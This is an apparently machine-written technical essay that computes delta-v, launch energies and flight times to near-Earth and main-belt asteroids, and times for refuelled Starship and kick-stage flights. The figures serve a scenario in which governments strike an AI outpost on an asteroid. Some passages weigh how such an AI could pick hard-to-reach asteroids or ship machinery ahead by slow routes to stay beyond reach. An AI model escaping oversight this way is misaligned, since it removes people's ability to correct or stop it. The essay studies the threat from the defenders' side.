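The result is close to the 28-month average for the asteroid in the 2024 exercise. That is partly a coincidence, but it suggests that an asteroid doesn't have to pass close to Earth for a strike to reach it within two or three years. The time needed depends more on how long Earth takes to return to the right place and how far the asteroid is from the Sun at that time.

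In one respect, a strike on an outpost is easier than planetary defence. A craft sent to deflect an asteroid has to arrive long before the collision date, so that a small push has time to build up into a miss, and it has to be heavy enough to move millions of tonnes of rock. In the 2024 exercise, deflecting the asteroid with impactors could take as many as 12 launches. A strike on machinery has no such deadline and doesn't have to move the asteroid, so it could carry a lighter payload, and the mass saved would allow a faster route.

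However, an AI could choose its asteroid, which would put the attacker at a disadvantage. Chabot and colleagues repeat a saying from their field that "the asteroid picks you", meaning that defenders must be ready for whatever turns up. An AI could instead look for an asteroid among the 10% that fall outside the Johns Hopkins limits. It would have to reach the asteroid too, and a target that is hard for a strike craft to reach is usually hard for a cargo craft. But an AI that could wait might send its machinery years ahead by a route too slow for a government that needed to strike soon.

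### The easiest asteroids to reach

NASA keeps a public list of the asteroids that astronauts could most easily visit, and it is a good place to look for the most favourable cases. Barbee, Abell and colleagues (2015), in *The Mission Accessibility of Near-Earth Asteroids*, give the conditions for a place on it. There must be at least one round trip that

- leaves Earth with a C3 of no more than 60
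- uses no more than 12 km/s of delta-v in total, starting from a 400 km orbit
- takes no more than 450 days, including at least 8 days at the asteroid
- comes back into the atmosphere at no more than 12 km/s.

The list had 1,382 asteroids in March 2015 and, according to the paper on human missions by Barbee and colleagues, 4,658 by December 2022. A crew could visit and return from 580 of the 1,382 with less delta-v than a return trip to the Moon's surface, and 49 needed less than a return trip to a low orbit around the Moon.

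A one-way strike is much less demanding than any of these trips because it needs only the first burn. A rocket that can achieve a C3 of 60, which takes 5.7 km/s from a 200 km orbit, can therefore reach every asteroid on the list. The outward flight always takes less than 15 months because the crew must be home by then. However, the list guarantees only one good launch date over about 25 years.

CNEOS warns that its list isn't complete. The search checks dates eight days apart and excludes mid-flight burns, gravity assists, and electric propulsion. An asteroid that isn't on the list may therefore still be fairly easy to hit, especially if it was left off only because a crew couldn't get home in time.

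Some asteroids on the list are far more accessible than others. CNEOS uses the number of workable round trips as a measure of accessibility. Sample records for three asteroids from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL, 2019) show more than 3.3 million such trips for 2000 SG344, which is 20 to 89 m wide. Anteros, which is about 2.3 km wide, has 14, while 2006 RH120 has almost 1.3 million but is at most 10 m wide.

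The lowest-delta-v round trip listed for 2000 SG344 leaves Earth on 22 April 2028 and reaches the asteroid 137 days later. Its C3 is 1.7 km²/s², so the departure burn from a 400 km orbit is 3.26 km/s, barely more than it takes to escape Earth. Matching the asteroid's speed takes another 0.13 km/s, so landing on it would take less total delta-v than hitting Ceres.

Such an easy target is a problem for a strike that relies on its own speed. A craft that didn't brake would hit at about 460 km/h, with less than a two-thousandth of DART's energy per kilogram. It would damage a solar panel or an antenna, but not much that was buried or armoured. An attacker would have to choose a faster route or send a payload that works after landing.

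A faster route can take a few weeks or less if the asteroid is nearby. When Earth overtakes the 1.05 AU asteroid from the earlier examples, the two are 7.5 million km apart and moving at nearly the same speed, so a craft with an excess speed of 5 km/s can cross the gap in about 17 days. It hits at about 5 km/s and uses 4.3 km/s of delta-v. With an excess speed of 10 km/s, the flight takes about nine days, less than twice as long as the slowest direct flight to the Moon.

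That chance comes once every 14 years for this asteroid. An attacker who can't wait has to send the craft on the long loop around the Sun, which takes up to about two years.

Asteroids with orbits like this are also rare. Beolchi, Pontani and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Energy Round-Trip Trajectories to Near-Earth Objects Using Low Thrust*, counted 80 of them among the 38,533 near-Earth objects known in June 2025, or about one in 480.

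The number of known near-Earth asteroids will probably grow quickly. NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, no earlier than September 2027. It will look closer to the Sun than ground-based telescopes can, in the region where asteroids with Earth-like orbits spend much of their time. *Predicted Discovery of Low-Delta V Targets Among the NEO Population* (Abell, Spahr and colleagues, 2025) predicts that it will find between 200,000 and 300,000 new objects, including some only about 10 m wide and many that need little delta-v to reach. A government would then have a better chance of knowing about an asteroid before an AI settled on it, and could work out launch windows in advance.

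## How long would it take to hit a target in the main asteroid belt?

A coasting flight to the main belt takes about 12 to 19 months by the route that needs the least delta-v, or four and a half to nine months at the highest launch energy currently available. Ceres, the largest target, takes 473 days by the first route and 208 days at the highest launch energy. These times exclude the wait for a launch window, which for Ceres opens every 466 days. NASA's missions to orbit asteroids in the belt, which took years to arrive, are a poor guide to strike times because those spacecraft had to stop at their targets.

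### The cheapest flight to Ceres, step by step

Suppose that Earth and Ceres move in circles in the same plane, with Ceres 2.77 AU from the Sun. *Asteroid mining with small spacecraft and its economic feasibility* (2018) gives compact formulas for the Hohmann transfer between two such orbits. With the asteroid's distance r in AU and speeds in km/s, they become

excess speed = 29.8 × (√(2r ÷ (1 + r)) − 1)

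closing speed = (29.8 ÷ √r) × (1 − √(2 ÷ (1 + r)))

where 29.8 is Earth's orbital speed. For Ceres, the first formula gives 29.8 × 0.212, or 6.3 km/s, which is a C3 of 40.

The paper adds the two speeds to get the total change in velocity, which for Ceres would be 11.2 km/s. That sum covers the journey around the Sun but leaves out Earth's gravity. A craft in a 200 km orbit has to leave it at √(11.01² + 40) = 12.69 km/s. It is already moving at 7.78 km/s, so the burn is 4.91 km/s. Because of the Oberth effect, this burn is smaller than the excess speed it produces.

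The transfer orbit to Ceres stretches from 1 AU to 2.77 AU from the Sun, so its semi-major axis is 1.885 AU. A full orbit would take 1.885^1.5 = 2.59 years, and the craft flies half of it in 473 days. Relative to the Sun, the craft starts at 36.1 km/s and slows to 13.0 km/s by arrival. Ceres, moving in the same direction at 17.9 km/s, hits it from behind at 4.9 km/s.

Vesta is closer, at 2.36 AU from the Sun. The same steps give an excess speed of 5.5 km/s, a C3 of 30 km²/s² and a burn of 4.5 km/s. The flight takes 398 days, and the spacecraft arrives at 4.4 km/s relative to Vesta. A Hohmann transfer takes 352 days to the inner edge of the belt and 576 days to the outer edge.

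### How a slightly bigger burn saves five months

A craft on the Hohmann transfer has almost no outward speed near the end, so it spends 172 of its 473 days covering the last 0.27 AU. Raising the C3 from 40 to 50 takes only 0.4 km/s more delta-v and shortens that stretch to 60 days and the whole flight to 313.

The table gives flights to Ceres that leave straight along Earth's path, with a hydrogen engine for the departure burn.

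| C3 (km²/s²) | Delta-v (km/s) | Flight time (days) | Closing speed (km/s) | Mass arriving from 100 tonnes in orbit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.9 | 473 | 4.9 | 33 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 313 | 8.3 | 30 |
| 60 | 5.7 | 273 | 10.5 | 28 |
| 80 | 6.4 | 232 | 13.6 | 23 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 208 | 16.0 | 20 |

The last row uses a C3 of 100 km²/s², which Barbee and colleagues give as the highest that any launcher currently offers. The excess speed is 10 km/s, so the craft starts around the Sun at 39.8 km/s. By the energy equation, half the long axis of its path is 4.63 AU, so the path would carry it out to 8.3 AU, far beyond Jupiter. The craft crosses Ceres's orbit early on this ellipse, while it is still moving fast.

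Kepler's equation gives the flight time:

time = (period ÷ 2π) × (E − e × sin E), where cos E = (1 − r ÷ a) ÷ e

Here e (0.784) measures how elongated the ellipse is, a is half its long axis, and E is an angle in radians that marks the craft's position. E is 1.032 at Ceres's distance and the period is 9.98 years, so the flight takes 0.57 years, or 208 days.

On arrival, the craft moves outward at 15.6 km/s and sideways at 14.4 km/s, while Ceres moves only sideways, at 17.9 km/s. Their sideways speeds differ by 3.5 km/s, so the closing speed is √(15.6² + 3.5²) = 16.0 km/s. Nearly all of it comes from the craft's outward motion, whereas on the Hohmann transfer all of it comes from Ceres catching up with the craft.

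With the same launch energy, a craft reaches Vesta in 164 days and hits it at about 17 km/s. It reaches the inner edge of the belt in 138 days and the outer edge in 270.

Each further increase in launch energy saves less time. Going from a C3 of 80 to 100 saves 24 days and reduces the delivered mass by about a seventh. A government that wanted to deliver a heavy payload would probably stop at 50 or 60, which already saves more than five months. One that relied on impact energy alone would have reason to go higher, because the extra speed more than makes up for the lost mass.

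### What Ceres's tilt changes

Ceres's orbit is tilted by 10.6 degrees to Earth's, so it travels as much as 0.5 AU above or below Earth's orbital plane. How much this matters depends on where Ceres is when the craft arrives.

If the craft reaches Ceres at a node, where Ceres crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, the departure burn is the same as before. Ceres crosses that plane at an angle, so the closing speed on the Hohmann transfer rises from 4.9 to 5.6 km/s. A craft that had to stop would need a bigger braking burn, but an impactor doesn't brake, so it needs no extra propellant. On the fast flight, the closing speed rises only from 16.0 to 16.2 km/s.

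Away from the nodes, the craft has to leave Earth on a tilted path, and the delta-v rises quickly. The figures below are the lowest for trips that use a single burn from a 200 km orbit and take less than one lap around the Sun. They treat Ceres's orbit as circular.

| Ceres's angle above or below Earth's plane, seen from the Sun | Lowest C3 (km²/s²) | Delta-v (km/s) | Flight time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
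| 0° (at a node) | 40 | 4.9 | 473 |
| 5.3° | 75 | 6.2 | about 315 |
| 10.6° (the maximum) | 123 | 7.8 | about 270 |

The flight times fall because the craft can no longer fly half a lap around the Sun and has to take a shorter, faster arc. A target on a tilted orbit therefore requires more launch energy rather than more time, as long as the rocket has energy to spare. With a C3 of 100, a craft can hit Ceres in about 220 days when Ceres is 5.3 degrees out of the plane, only 12 days longer than at a node.

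When Ceres is more than about 8 degrees out of the plane of Earth's orbit, as it is about two-fifths of the time, a C3 of 100 isn't enough for a single-burn flight. Turning the craft partway takes no less delta-v. If a craft on a Hohmann transfer turned a quarter of a lap before arrival to reach Ceres at its highest point above the plane, the turn alone would take 4.5 km/s. Adding an upper stage to the rocket would help, but it would reduce the payload.

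Waiting for the next window would also help. Ceres moves about 100 degrees around its orbit between windows. In this simplified model, if Ceres is too far out of the plane at one window, it is always within reach at the next. The wait is more than a year, so a planner would need to know in advance which windows were bad.

### A map of the whole belt

Ceres and Vesta are the two most massive objects in the belt, but an AI could build on any of a very large number of others. Taylor and colleagues calculated the delta-v needed to reach nearly all the asteroids known in 2017. They started with about 720,000 objects of all kinds in the Minor Planet Center's database and dropped about 100,000 whose orbits were too uncertain, which left 596,713 in the main belt. All their figures are for a rendezvous that starts in a circular orbit 100 km above the Earth.

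They computed two routes for each asteroid and kept the one that needed less delta-v. In the two-burn route, the craft leaves when Earth is directly across the Sun from one of the asteroid's nodes. It coasts to that node, then makes a single burn to match the asteroid's speed, direction and orbital tilt. The method uses the node farther from the Sun, where the craft moves more slowly and changing direction takes less delta-v.

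In the three-burn route, the craft heads for the point where the asteroid is farthest from the Sun. That point usually lies outside the plane of Earth's orbit, so the craft makes an extra burn a quarter of a lap around the Sun before arrival to tilt its path. The last burn matches the asteroid's velocity. Turning in mid-flight is inefficient because the craft is still moving fast, so this route suits asteroids whose orbits are only slightly tilted. It needed less delta-v for only 13.4% of the belt, but for 12 of the 19 easiest targets.

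The median asteroid needs 9.96 km/s, and very few need much less.

| Rendezvous delta-v below (km/s) | Number of main-belt asteroids |
|---|---|
| 8.5 | 34,760 |
| 8.0 | 3,986 |
| 7.5 | 96 |
| 7.0 | 4 |

The tilt of an asteroid's orbit affects the delta-v needed to reach it more than its distance does. Reaching an asteroid near Jupiter's distance, 5.2 AU, takes no more than 13 km/s if its tilt is below 15 degrees. In the main belt, it takes about 13 km/s at a tilt of 25 degrees and about 16 km/s at 30 degrees. The 19 easiest targets all have tilts of about 4 degrees or less, and most of them orbit near the belt's inner edge. Flights to them take 282 to 535 days.

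None of the 19 is more than 5 km across, and they are typically several hundred metres wide. That would still be plenty for an outpost, since an asteroid 600 m wide holds more than 200 million tonnes of rock.

All these figures assume perfect timing. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the right alignment may take a long time to come around, and the map does not show when it will occur.

### Why the older estimate doesn't fit the belt

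Before this map, most quick estimates of asteroid delta-v came from formulas that Eugene Shoemaker and Eleanor Helin published in 1978 for asteroids that cross or approach Earth's orbit. The astronomer Lance Benner used the formulas to compile a list of near-Earth asteroids, again for a rendezvous from low Earth orbit. *Ultra-Low Delta-v Objects and the Human Exploration of Asteroids* (2011) found a strong peak in that list at 6.65 km/s, with 65 of 6,699 asteroids below 4.5 km/s. According to *How Many Ore-Bearing Asteroids?* (2013), a limit of 5.7 km/s is enough to reach a quarter of them.

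Comparing these numbers with the belt's median of almost 10 km/s makes the belt look much harder to reach than it is. The Shoemaker–Helin formulas assume that each asteroid comes closest to the Sun where it crosses the plane of Earth's orbit. Its farthest point then lies in that plane too, so a craft can correct for the tilt and match speeds in one burn at the slowest part of the orbit. Few real orbits fit this assumption. In the belt, asteroids that nearly fit it need 1.15 km/s less on average than those whose closest and farthest points lie well out of the plane.

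Taylor and colleagues' method gave a median delta-v of 9.22 km/s for near-Earth asteroids, compared with 7.04 km/s from Benner's list. Adopting the Shoemaker–Helin assumption lowered their median to 7.59 km/s, so the assumption accounts for most of the gap. They think the rest comes from burns that Shoemaker and Helin tailored to particular types of near-Earth orbit. Their own method isn't designed for those orbits, so 9.22 km/s is probably too high.

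Measured the same way, a typical belt asteroid needs less than 1 km/s more delta-v than a typical near-Earth one. The near-Earth group has many more easy targets, but the belt is so much larger that above about 8 km/s it has more asteroids in total.

### Reading the map for a strike

Taylor and colleagues wrote for miners, who need a second burn to stop at the asteroid, but an attacker needs only the first. For an asteroid on a circular orbit, hitting it at a node takes about 4.3 km/s at the belt's inner edge and 5.3 km/s at its outer edge, whatever the orbit's tilt. That is roughly half the delta-v shown on the map for a typical rendezvous.

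The paper's example of a flight to asteroid 271774, the easiest target on the map, shows how braking reduces the payload. An Atlas V rocket sends 4,830 kg towards the asteroid at a C3 of 17 km²/s², which would take about 4.0 km/s of delta-v from a 200 km orbit. The craft arrives after 352 days and has to brake by 2.56 km/s to match the asteroid's speed, which leaves 2,700 kg. Without the braking burn, all 4,830 kg would hit the asteroid with the energy of about 3.8 tonnes of TNT, somewhat more than DART delivered. A faster route would deliver much more energy per kilogram.

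The difference between hitting an asteroid and landing on it is even larger for the asteroids that the map shows as needing the most delta-v. For one at Ceres's distance with an orbit tilted by 30 degrees, a strike at a node, where the asteroid crosses Earth's orbital plane, still takes 4.9 km/s. The closing speed rises to about 9 km/s because the asteroid crosses the plane steeply. An AI that wanted to settle there would have to land its machinery, which takes the additional delta-v needed to match the tilted orbit. The map is therefore a better guide to where an AI could settle than to what a government could hit.

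The AI would gain time in return, because the asteroid reaches a node only about once every two years, and Earth also has to be in the right place when a craft leaves to meet it. Away from the nodes, it is far harder to hit than Ceres, so a government might have to wait several years for a low-delta-v route.

### Why Dawn and Psyche took years

Two NASA missions to the belt provide real flight times, and both were slow. Dawn launched on 27 September 2007, flew past Mars in February 2009, and reached Vesta on 16 July 2011, according to NASA. The trip to Vesta took 3.8 years, about three and a half times as long as a Hohmann transfer. Dawn orbited Vesta for almost 14 months, left in September 2012, and arrived at Ceres on 6 March 2015, more than seven years after launch.

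The Psyche spacecraft is on its way to the asteroid Psyche, a metal-rich body about 280 km across. It launched on a Falcon Heavy on 13 October 2023 and, by Barbee and colleagues' dates, should arrive in July 2029, five years and nine months after launch. The asteroid orbits about 2.9 AU from the Sun, and a Hohmann transfer to that distance takes 501 days.

Much of the delay comes from both spacecraft's electric engines, which use solar power to expel charged xenon atoms at high speed. NASA JPL's *Pedal to the Metal* (2026) puts Psyche's thrust at no more than 250 millinewtons, about the weight of an AA battery. Psyche weighed about 2,800 kg at launch, so its engine changed its speed by at most 8 metres per second per day. At that rate, a change of 1 km/s would take about four months, while a chemical upper stage can supply it in minutes.

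Psyche also spent its first two and a half years getting into position for a propellant-saving flyby of Mars in May 2026. It has been thrusting almost continuously since 28 September 2026, stopping about once a week to contact Earth. Within a few months it will have to start reducing power, eventually to about half, because sunlight weakens with distance from the Sun.

Planners accepted these delays because both spacecraft had to match speed with their targets, and Dawn had to do it twice. According to HyperPhysics' *Dawn Mission*, Dawn's engines supplied more than 6.7 km/s of delta-v, a record at the time. Chemical engines would have needed far more propellant to do the same. Psyche launched with 1,090 kg of xenon and had used only about a third of it after three years.

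Landing a robot on an asteroid or capturing an AI's computers would pose the same problem, and the flight would probably take well over a year even with chemical engines. An attacker who only wanted to hit the asteroid could avoid most of what made Dawn and Psyche slow.

### New Horizons is the better comparison

New Horizons, the probe to Pluto, crossed the belt without stopping. According to Guo and Farquhar's *New Horizons Mission Design*, it launched on 19 January 2006 with a C3 of 157.75 km²/s². It passed the orbit of Mars after 78 days. On 13 June, 145 days after launch, it was 2.46 AU from the Sun, beyond Vesta's average distance. In a 2006 SpaceRef column, *NASA New Horizons*, the mission's lead scientist, Alan Stern, expected it to pass Ceres's distance by the end of July, just over six months after launch.

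These dates agree well with the calculations above. For the same C3, Kepler's equation gives 171 days to reach 2.77 AU, Ceres's average distance from the Sun, and Ceres was farther out than that in mid-2006. New Horizons reached Jupiter, almost twice as far out as Ceres, in 404 days, less time than a Hohmann transfer to Ceres takes.

New Horizons flew to the asteroid belt much as an impactor would, with the rocket supplying nearly all its speed before it coasted. The launch was so accurate that correcting its errors took a speed change of only about 18 metres per second. On 13 June 2006, the spacecraft passed 102,000 km from 2002 JF56, a belt asteroid 3 to 5 km wide. SpaceRef gives the relative speed as over 70,000 km/h, or more than 19 km/s. If the 478 kg spacecraft had hit the asteroid at that speed, it would have released the energy of about 22 tonnes of TNT, eight times as much as DART's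 impact.

New Horizons was also an extreme case because it was a very light craft on a large rocket. Reaching its C3 with one burn from a 200 km orbit takes 8.9 km/s. (Guo and Farquhar give its departure speed as 16.2 km/s, which implies a burn of only 8.4 km/s, but the craft was already well above 200 km when it reached that speed.) For a heavier impactor on a rocket that can reach a C3 of 100, the 208-day flight is a more realistic estimate, only about five weeks longer.

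The flight past 2002 JF56 was luck. Stern's team found the opportunity in May, months after launch, and planned the observations in six weeks. In an earlier column, SpaceRef's *NASA New Horizon's Mission* (2006), Stern explained that he had decided against aiming for an asteroid because it would have used about half the fuel reserved for objects beyond Pluto, and the only asteroids within reach would have been a few kilometres wide. The belt is so empty that the team had expected to come no closer than 1 to 3 million km to any asteroid by chance. An impactor is therefore very unlikely to run into anything on the way. However, if a government learned after launch that the outpost was on a different asteroid, the craft would almost certainly be unable to reach it, and the government would have to launch another.

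## How much time can bigger rockets, refuelling and new engines save?

A large rocket that refuels in orbit and carries extra stages could cut the flight to Ceres from 208 days to between about 120 and 150. Engines with a faster exhaust would let more mass make that trip but wouldn't shorten it much further. Refuelling increases the payload far more than it shortens the flight, raising the mass that can reach Ceres in about 208 days from less than a tonne to roughly 100 tonnes. But the tanker flights add weeks or months unless they are finished before the order to strike. An ordinary rocket can hit the Moon within a day or two, so refuelling would usually delay a strike there.

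### What existing rockets can launch

The highest C3 available today is about 100 km²/s², from a Falcon Heavy that SpaceX doesn't try to recover. Barbee and colleagues expect VC6, a planned version of the American rocket Vulcan, to match it. *Project Lyra* (Hibberd, 2023), a study of how to chase an interstellar object, lists payload figures for several rockets and takes those for the Falcon Heavy from NASA's online performance tool.

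| C3 (km²/s²) | Example | Ariane 6, four boosters (tonnes) | Falcon Heavy, not recovered (tonnes) | SLS Block 2 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just escaping Earth | 8.6 | 15.0 | 46 |
| 12 | Mars | 6.9 | 11.9 | 37 |
| 40 | Ceres in 473 days | – | about 6.4 | – |
| 84 | Jupiter | None | 1.9 | 8 |
| 100 | Ceres in 208 days | – | 0.75 | – |

SLS Block 2 is a larger version of NASA's Moon rocket that has never flown, so its figures are design estimates. The Falcon Heavy's payload at a C3 of 40 comes from a curve in *High-temperature photovoltaics for solar-electric Oberth maneuvers* (2026):

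payload = 15.2 tonnes × e^(−C3 ÷ 46)

By this formula, the payload halves each time the C3 rises by 32. The formula agrees well with the impactor masses that Barbee and colleagues used at C3s of 26 and 61. At a C3 of 100, it gives 1.7 tonnes, more than twice NASA's figure, because the weight of the empty upper stage matters most near the rocket's limit. The Falcon stage that hit the Moon weighed about 4 tonnes, more than five times NASA's payload figure at a C3 of 100.

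An impactor could stay attached to the empty stage for extra mass. At 16 km/s, the two together would hit Ceres with the energy of about 145 tonnes of TNT, compared with 23 tonnes for the payload alone. But the stage is a long, hollow tube, which makes a shallow crater, as the Falcon impact showed, and the impactor's small engines would have to steer a much heavier craft.

NASA's figures are on the cautious side. The curve above lies at least 1.6 tonnes below SpaceX's quoted performance, and the NASA Launch Services Program warns that performance under its contracts often differs from what launch companies advertise. Recovering the boosters reduces the payload by far more. The NASA Launch Services Program (2020) estimated that a Falcon Heavy could send 14.9 tonnes just past escape speed if SpaceX discarded the boosters, and 6.6 tonnes if it recovered them.

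A government might not be able to count on this rocket for long. Smith (2026) reports in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* that SpaceX is phasing out its Falcon rockets in favour of the much larger Starship. Starship can't yet do the same job because of its weight.

### What an extra stage adds

A kick stage, a small solid-fuel rocket on top of the launcher, avoids much of the dead weight. It fires after the launcher's own upper stage has burned out and dropped away, so it pushes only the payload and a light casing. *Ice Giants Pre-Decadal Survey Mission Study Report* (2025) gives maximum C3s of 60 for the Atlas V, 100 for the Delta IV Heavy and 135 for SLS Block 1B, rising to 225 for all three with the best kick stage. According to the same report, a kick stage doesn't help at low C3, where the payload already outweighs the empty upper stage.

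The STAR 48B, a common kick stage, weighs 2,137 kg, of which 2,013 kg is propellant, and has an exhaust speed of 2.8 km/s. Suppose a Falcon Heavy carries one of these and an impactor of 2.5 tonnes. Together they weigh 4.6 tonnes, which the rocket can send to a C3 of about 55, so they leave the 200 km altitude at 13.3 km/s. The kick stage fires at once, while the craft is still close to Earth, and adds

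2.8 × ln(4.64 ÷ 2.62) = 1.6 km/s

That brings the craft to 14.9 km/s, or a C3 of about 100. The kick stage more than triples the payload, from 0.75 to 2.5 tonnes. By the same calculation, it adds only about an eighth at a C3 of 40.

A planner could use the kick stage to save time instead. A 1.5-tonne payload could reach a C3 of about 130 and get to Ceres in 186 days, while a half-tonne payload could reach about 200 and get there in 156 days. These estimates may be slightly optimistic. *Double Gravity-Assist Rendezvous Trajectory to Halley's Comet Using Deep-Space Low Thrust* (2026) assumes 1.5 tonnes for heavy launchers with a STAR 48, but only up to a C3 of 120, and reports finding no data for the Falcon Heavy or Vulcan above 100. Other rockets have gone higher with light payloads. *Launch Vehicle High-Energy Performance Dataset* (Girija, 2023) lists the record C3 as New Horizons' 157, just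 ahead of about 154 for NASA's Parker Solar Probe.

Increasing from 100 to 130 shortens the flight by only three weeks, but it also lets a craft reach Ceres when the asteroid is farthest from Earth's orbital plane. A government with a kick stage ready could therefore use launch windows it would otherwise have to skip, and avoid waiting more than a year.

### Why a full tank in orbit changes the sums

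Starship has two stages, a booster and a ship about 52 m long. The ship is meant to return to Earth and fly again, so it carries a heat shield, flaps and landing equipment. It burns most of its propellant on the way up. Hibberd estimated that Starship could put 150 tonnes into low Earth orbit but could not send any payload directly to escape velocity, because the nearly empty ship is too heavy for the propellant it has left.

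Refilling the tanks in orbit reverses this. Other rockets lift the propellant, so the ship starts its departure burn with full tanks. Hibberd estimated a full load at 1,200 tonnes, delivered by eight tanker flights of 150 tonnes each. His results are consistent with an empty ship of about 100 tonnes and an exhaust speed of 3.7 km/s.

Take such a ship with a payload of 100 tonnes. It weighs 1,400 tonnes before the burn and 200 after it, so its delta-v is

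3.7 × ln(1,400 ÷ 200) = 7.2 km/s

It was already orbiting at 7.8 km/s, so it leaves at 15.0 km/s, with a C3 of about 103 km²/s². The Falcon Heavy can reach roughly that C3 at most, with less than a hundredth of the payload.

The payload is much less certain for faster flights. *Catching 3I/ATLAS Using a Solar Oberth* (Hibberd, Eubanks and Hein, 2026) gives a payload of 18 tonnes at a C3 of 130 for a fully fuelled Starship Block 3, the newest type. The masses in the example above would give 53 tonnes. An empty ship 35 tonnes heavier, with the same propellant, would explain the whole difference, because each extra tonne of ship takes a tonne from the payload. Losing a tonne hardly matters to a craft carrying 100 tonnes but is serious for one carrying 20. SpaceX could build a lighter ship for a one-way trip, without the heat shield or flaps.

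A fully fuelled Starship could also carry a kick stage. With a CASTOR 30XL, a 26-tonne solid stage, it could send a 10-tonne impactor off at a C3 of 230 to 260, depending on which figure for Starship's empty mass is right. The impactor would reach Ceres in 141 to 147 days. This and the other Starship estimates leave out the small losses from burns that last several minutes.

Refuelling in a higher orbit would also help. NASA may use Starship as the lander for Artemis IV, the first planned Moon landing of the Artemis programme. *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (Dinner, 2026) describes how it would refuel. Tankers first fill a depot ship in low Earth orbit. The lander fills up at the depot and climbs to a "final tanking orbit". More tankers then refill the depot, which follows the lander up and tops it off.

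A strike mission could use the same method. The ship with 100 tonnes of payload could fill its tanks in an elongated orbit that rises to about 25,000 km and dips to 200 km, where it moves at 10 km/s. If it burns at the low point, the same delta-v of 7.2 km/s takes it to a C3 of about 175, and it reaches Ceres in 165 days instead of 206. This requires more tanker flights, because the depot uses propellant to climb to the higher orbit.

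### How far Starship has got

Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th flight. WFIT's *SpaceX's Starship launches on first orbital mission from Texas* (2026) reported that one of the ship's six engines failed on the way up. SpaceX still sent it to orbit and released 26 satellites, but shortened the flight from ten hours to three. On the 15th flight, in November, the launch tower caught the returning ship, according to Geekweek's *Starship po 15. locie*. SpaceX needs to recover its ships routinely to fly tankers often and cheaply.

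Nobody has refuelled one Starship from another. Spacecraft have passed room-temperature propellants to each other since 1978, but Starship burns liquid methane and liquid oxygen, which must be kept very cold. Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) reports that SpaceX has moved several tonnes of oxygen between tanks inside a single ship. SpaceX plans to try a transfer between two ships in early 2027, which will take two launches.

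Estimates of how many tankers a Moon landing needs differ by a factor of almost four. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety panel, said in October 2026 that the latest figure was about 22. Elon Musk replied that it would be 6 to 8. The next day NASA's Artemis programme manager, Jeremy Parsons, said the agency had not expected as many as 22 and that Musk's range was closer to SpaceX's plans. But NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, called that range Starship's "ultimate potential end state", according to Thomas in *Elon Musk Says Starship Needs Just 6–8 Refueling Launches to Reach Moon*. CBS News' *Watch Live* gave about 15, and a US government audit in 2021 allowed for up to 16.

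The disagreement is mostly about how much propellant each tanker delivers and how much boils away before the lander uses it. If the total is 1,200 tonnes, delivering it takes eight flights at 150 tonnes each, or 22 at about 55. Early tankers will probably deliver closer to 55 tonnes, so a government planning a strike in the next few years should expect to need more flights than Musk suggests.

### Why a strike needs fewer tankers than a landing

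A Moon lander has to brake, touch down and climb back to lunar orbit. That takes at least 7.6 km/s from low Earth orbit, with 5.7 km/s for the landing and about 1.9 km/s for the climb. An impactor needs only the departure burn. The table assumes a ship that weighs 100 tonnes empty, carries 20 tonnes of payload and loses no propellant to boil-off.

| Mission | Delta-v (km/s) | Propellant (tonnes) | Tankers, 150 tonnes each | Tankers, 55 tonnes each |
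|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the Moon in 2.1 days | 3.2 | 167 | 2 | 4 |
| Hit Ceres in 473 days | 4.9 | 332 | 3 | 7 |
| Hit Ceres in 273 days | 5.7 | 437 | 3 | 8 |
| Hit Ceres in 208 days | 7.1 | 695 | 5 | 13 |
| Land on the Moon and return to lunar orbit | 7.6 | 816 | 6 | 15 |

The last row is close to the published estimates for a landing, except Precourt's. A real landing needs somewhat more, because Starship would also push the astronauts' capsule to the Moon and would lose propellant while waiting for them. A strike craft could leave as soon as it was full.

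Refuelling makes little sense for a strike on the Moon, because a Falcon Heavy can send 15 tonnes there on a two-day flight without it. For the asteroid belt, whether refuelling is worthwhile depends on how quickly the tankers can fly. Jalopnik's *SpaceX Starship Will Need To Re-Fuel 22 Times In Space* calculates that at two launches a week, 22 tankers would take about three months and six would take about three weeks. Musk expects to reach that rate by the end of 2027. Starship's last three flights, in July, September and November 2026, were about two months apart. At that pace, even three tankers would take half a year, and propellant already in the depot would be boiling off while it waited for the rest.

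If the launch window to Ceres is open when the order comes, a Falcon Heavy with a kick stage can leave as soon as it is ready and arrive 208 days later with 2.5 tonnes. A refuelled Starship with its own kick stage makes the trip about two months faster, but it arrives later than the Falcon Heavy if its tankers take longer than that to refuel it. In that case, a government would refuel only to deliver more mass. If the next window is a year away, the tankers can fly during the wait without delaying the launch. A depot filled in peacetime would remove any refuelling delay, though someone would have to keep topping it up.

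Without tankers, Starship could still carry two solid stages to low orbit as cargo, the CASTOR 30XL and the 14-tonne CASTOR 30B, with a 2.5-tonne impactor on top. The stack weighs 43 tonnes. Fired one after the other, the two stages supply 7.1 km/s, enough for the 208-day flight. This is no better than a Falcon Heavy with a STAR 48B, but it would be a useful substitute once SpaceX stops flying Falcons.

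### What nuclear and electric engines can do

An engine with a faster exhaust uses less propellant, but it usually has less thrust, so its burns take longer. The power in the exhaust is half the thrust multiplied by the exhaust speed, so a faster exhaust requires more power for the same thrust. Chemical rockets get enormous power from burning their propellant, but relying on combustion also limits their exhaust speed to about 4.4 km/s with hydrogen and oxygen.

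A nuclear thermal engine pumps liquid hydrogen through a hot reactor and lets it expand out of a nozzle. The exhaust reaches about 9 km/s, twice as fast as from the best chemical engines, and the thrust is still high enough to complete a burn in minutes or hours. After a delta-v of 15 km/s, a spacecraft that started with a mass of 100 tonnes in low orbit would have 19 tonnes left, compared with 3.3 tonnes for a single hydrogen-oxygen stage.

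The large tank and heavy reactor offset part of that advantage. The 81 tonnes of liquid hydrogen in this example would fill more than 1,100 cubic metres. An engine with 100 kilonewtons of thrust (about the weight of 10 tonnes) would also take two hours to use all the hydrogen. By then the craft would be far from Earth and would have lost much of the benefit of the Oberth effect. A planner would want a stronger engine, or several short burns on successive passes close to Earth.

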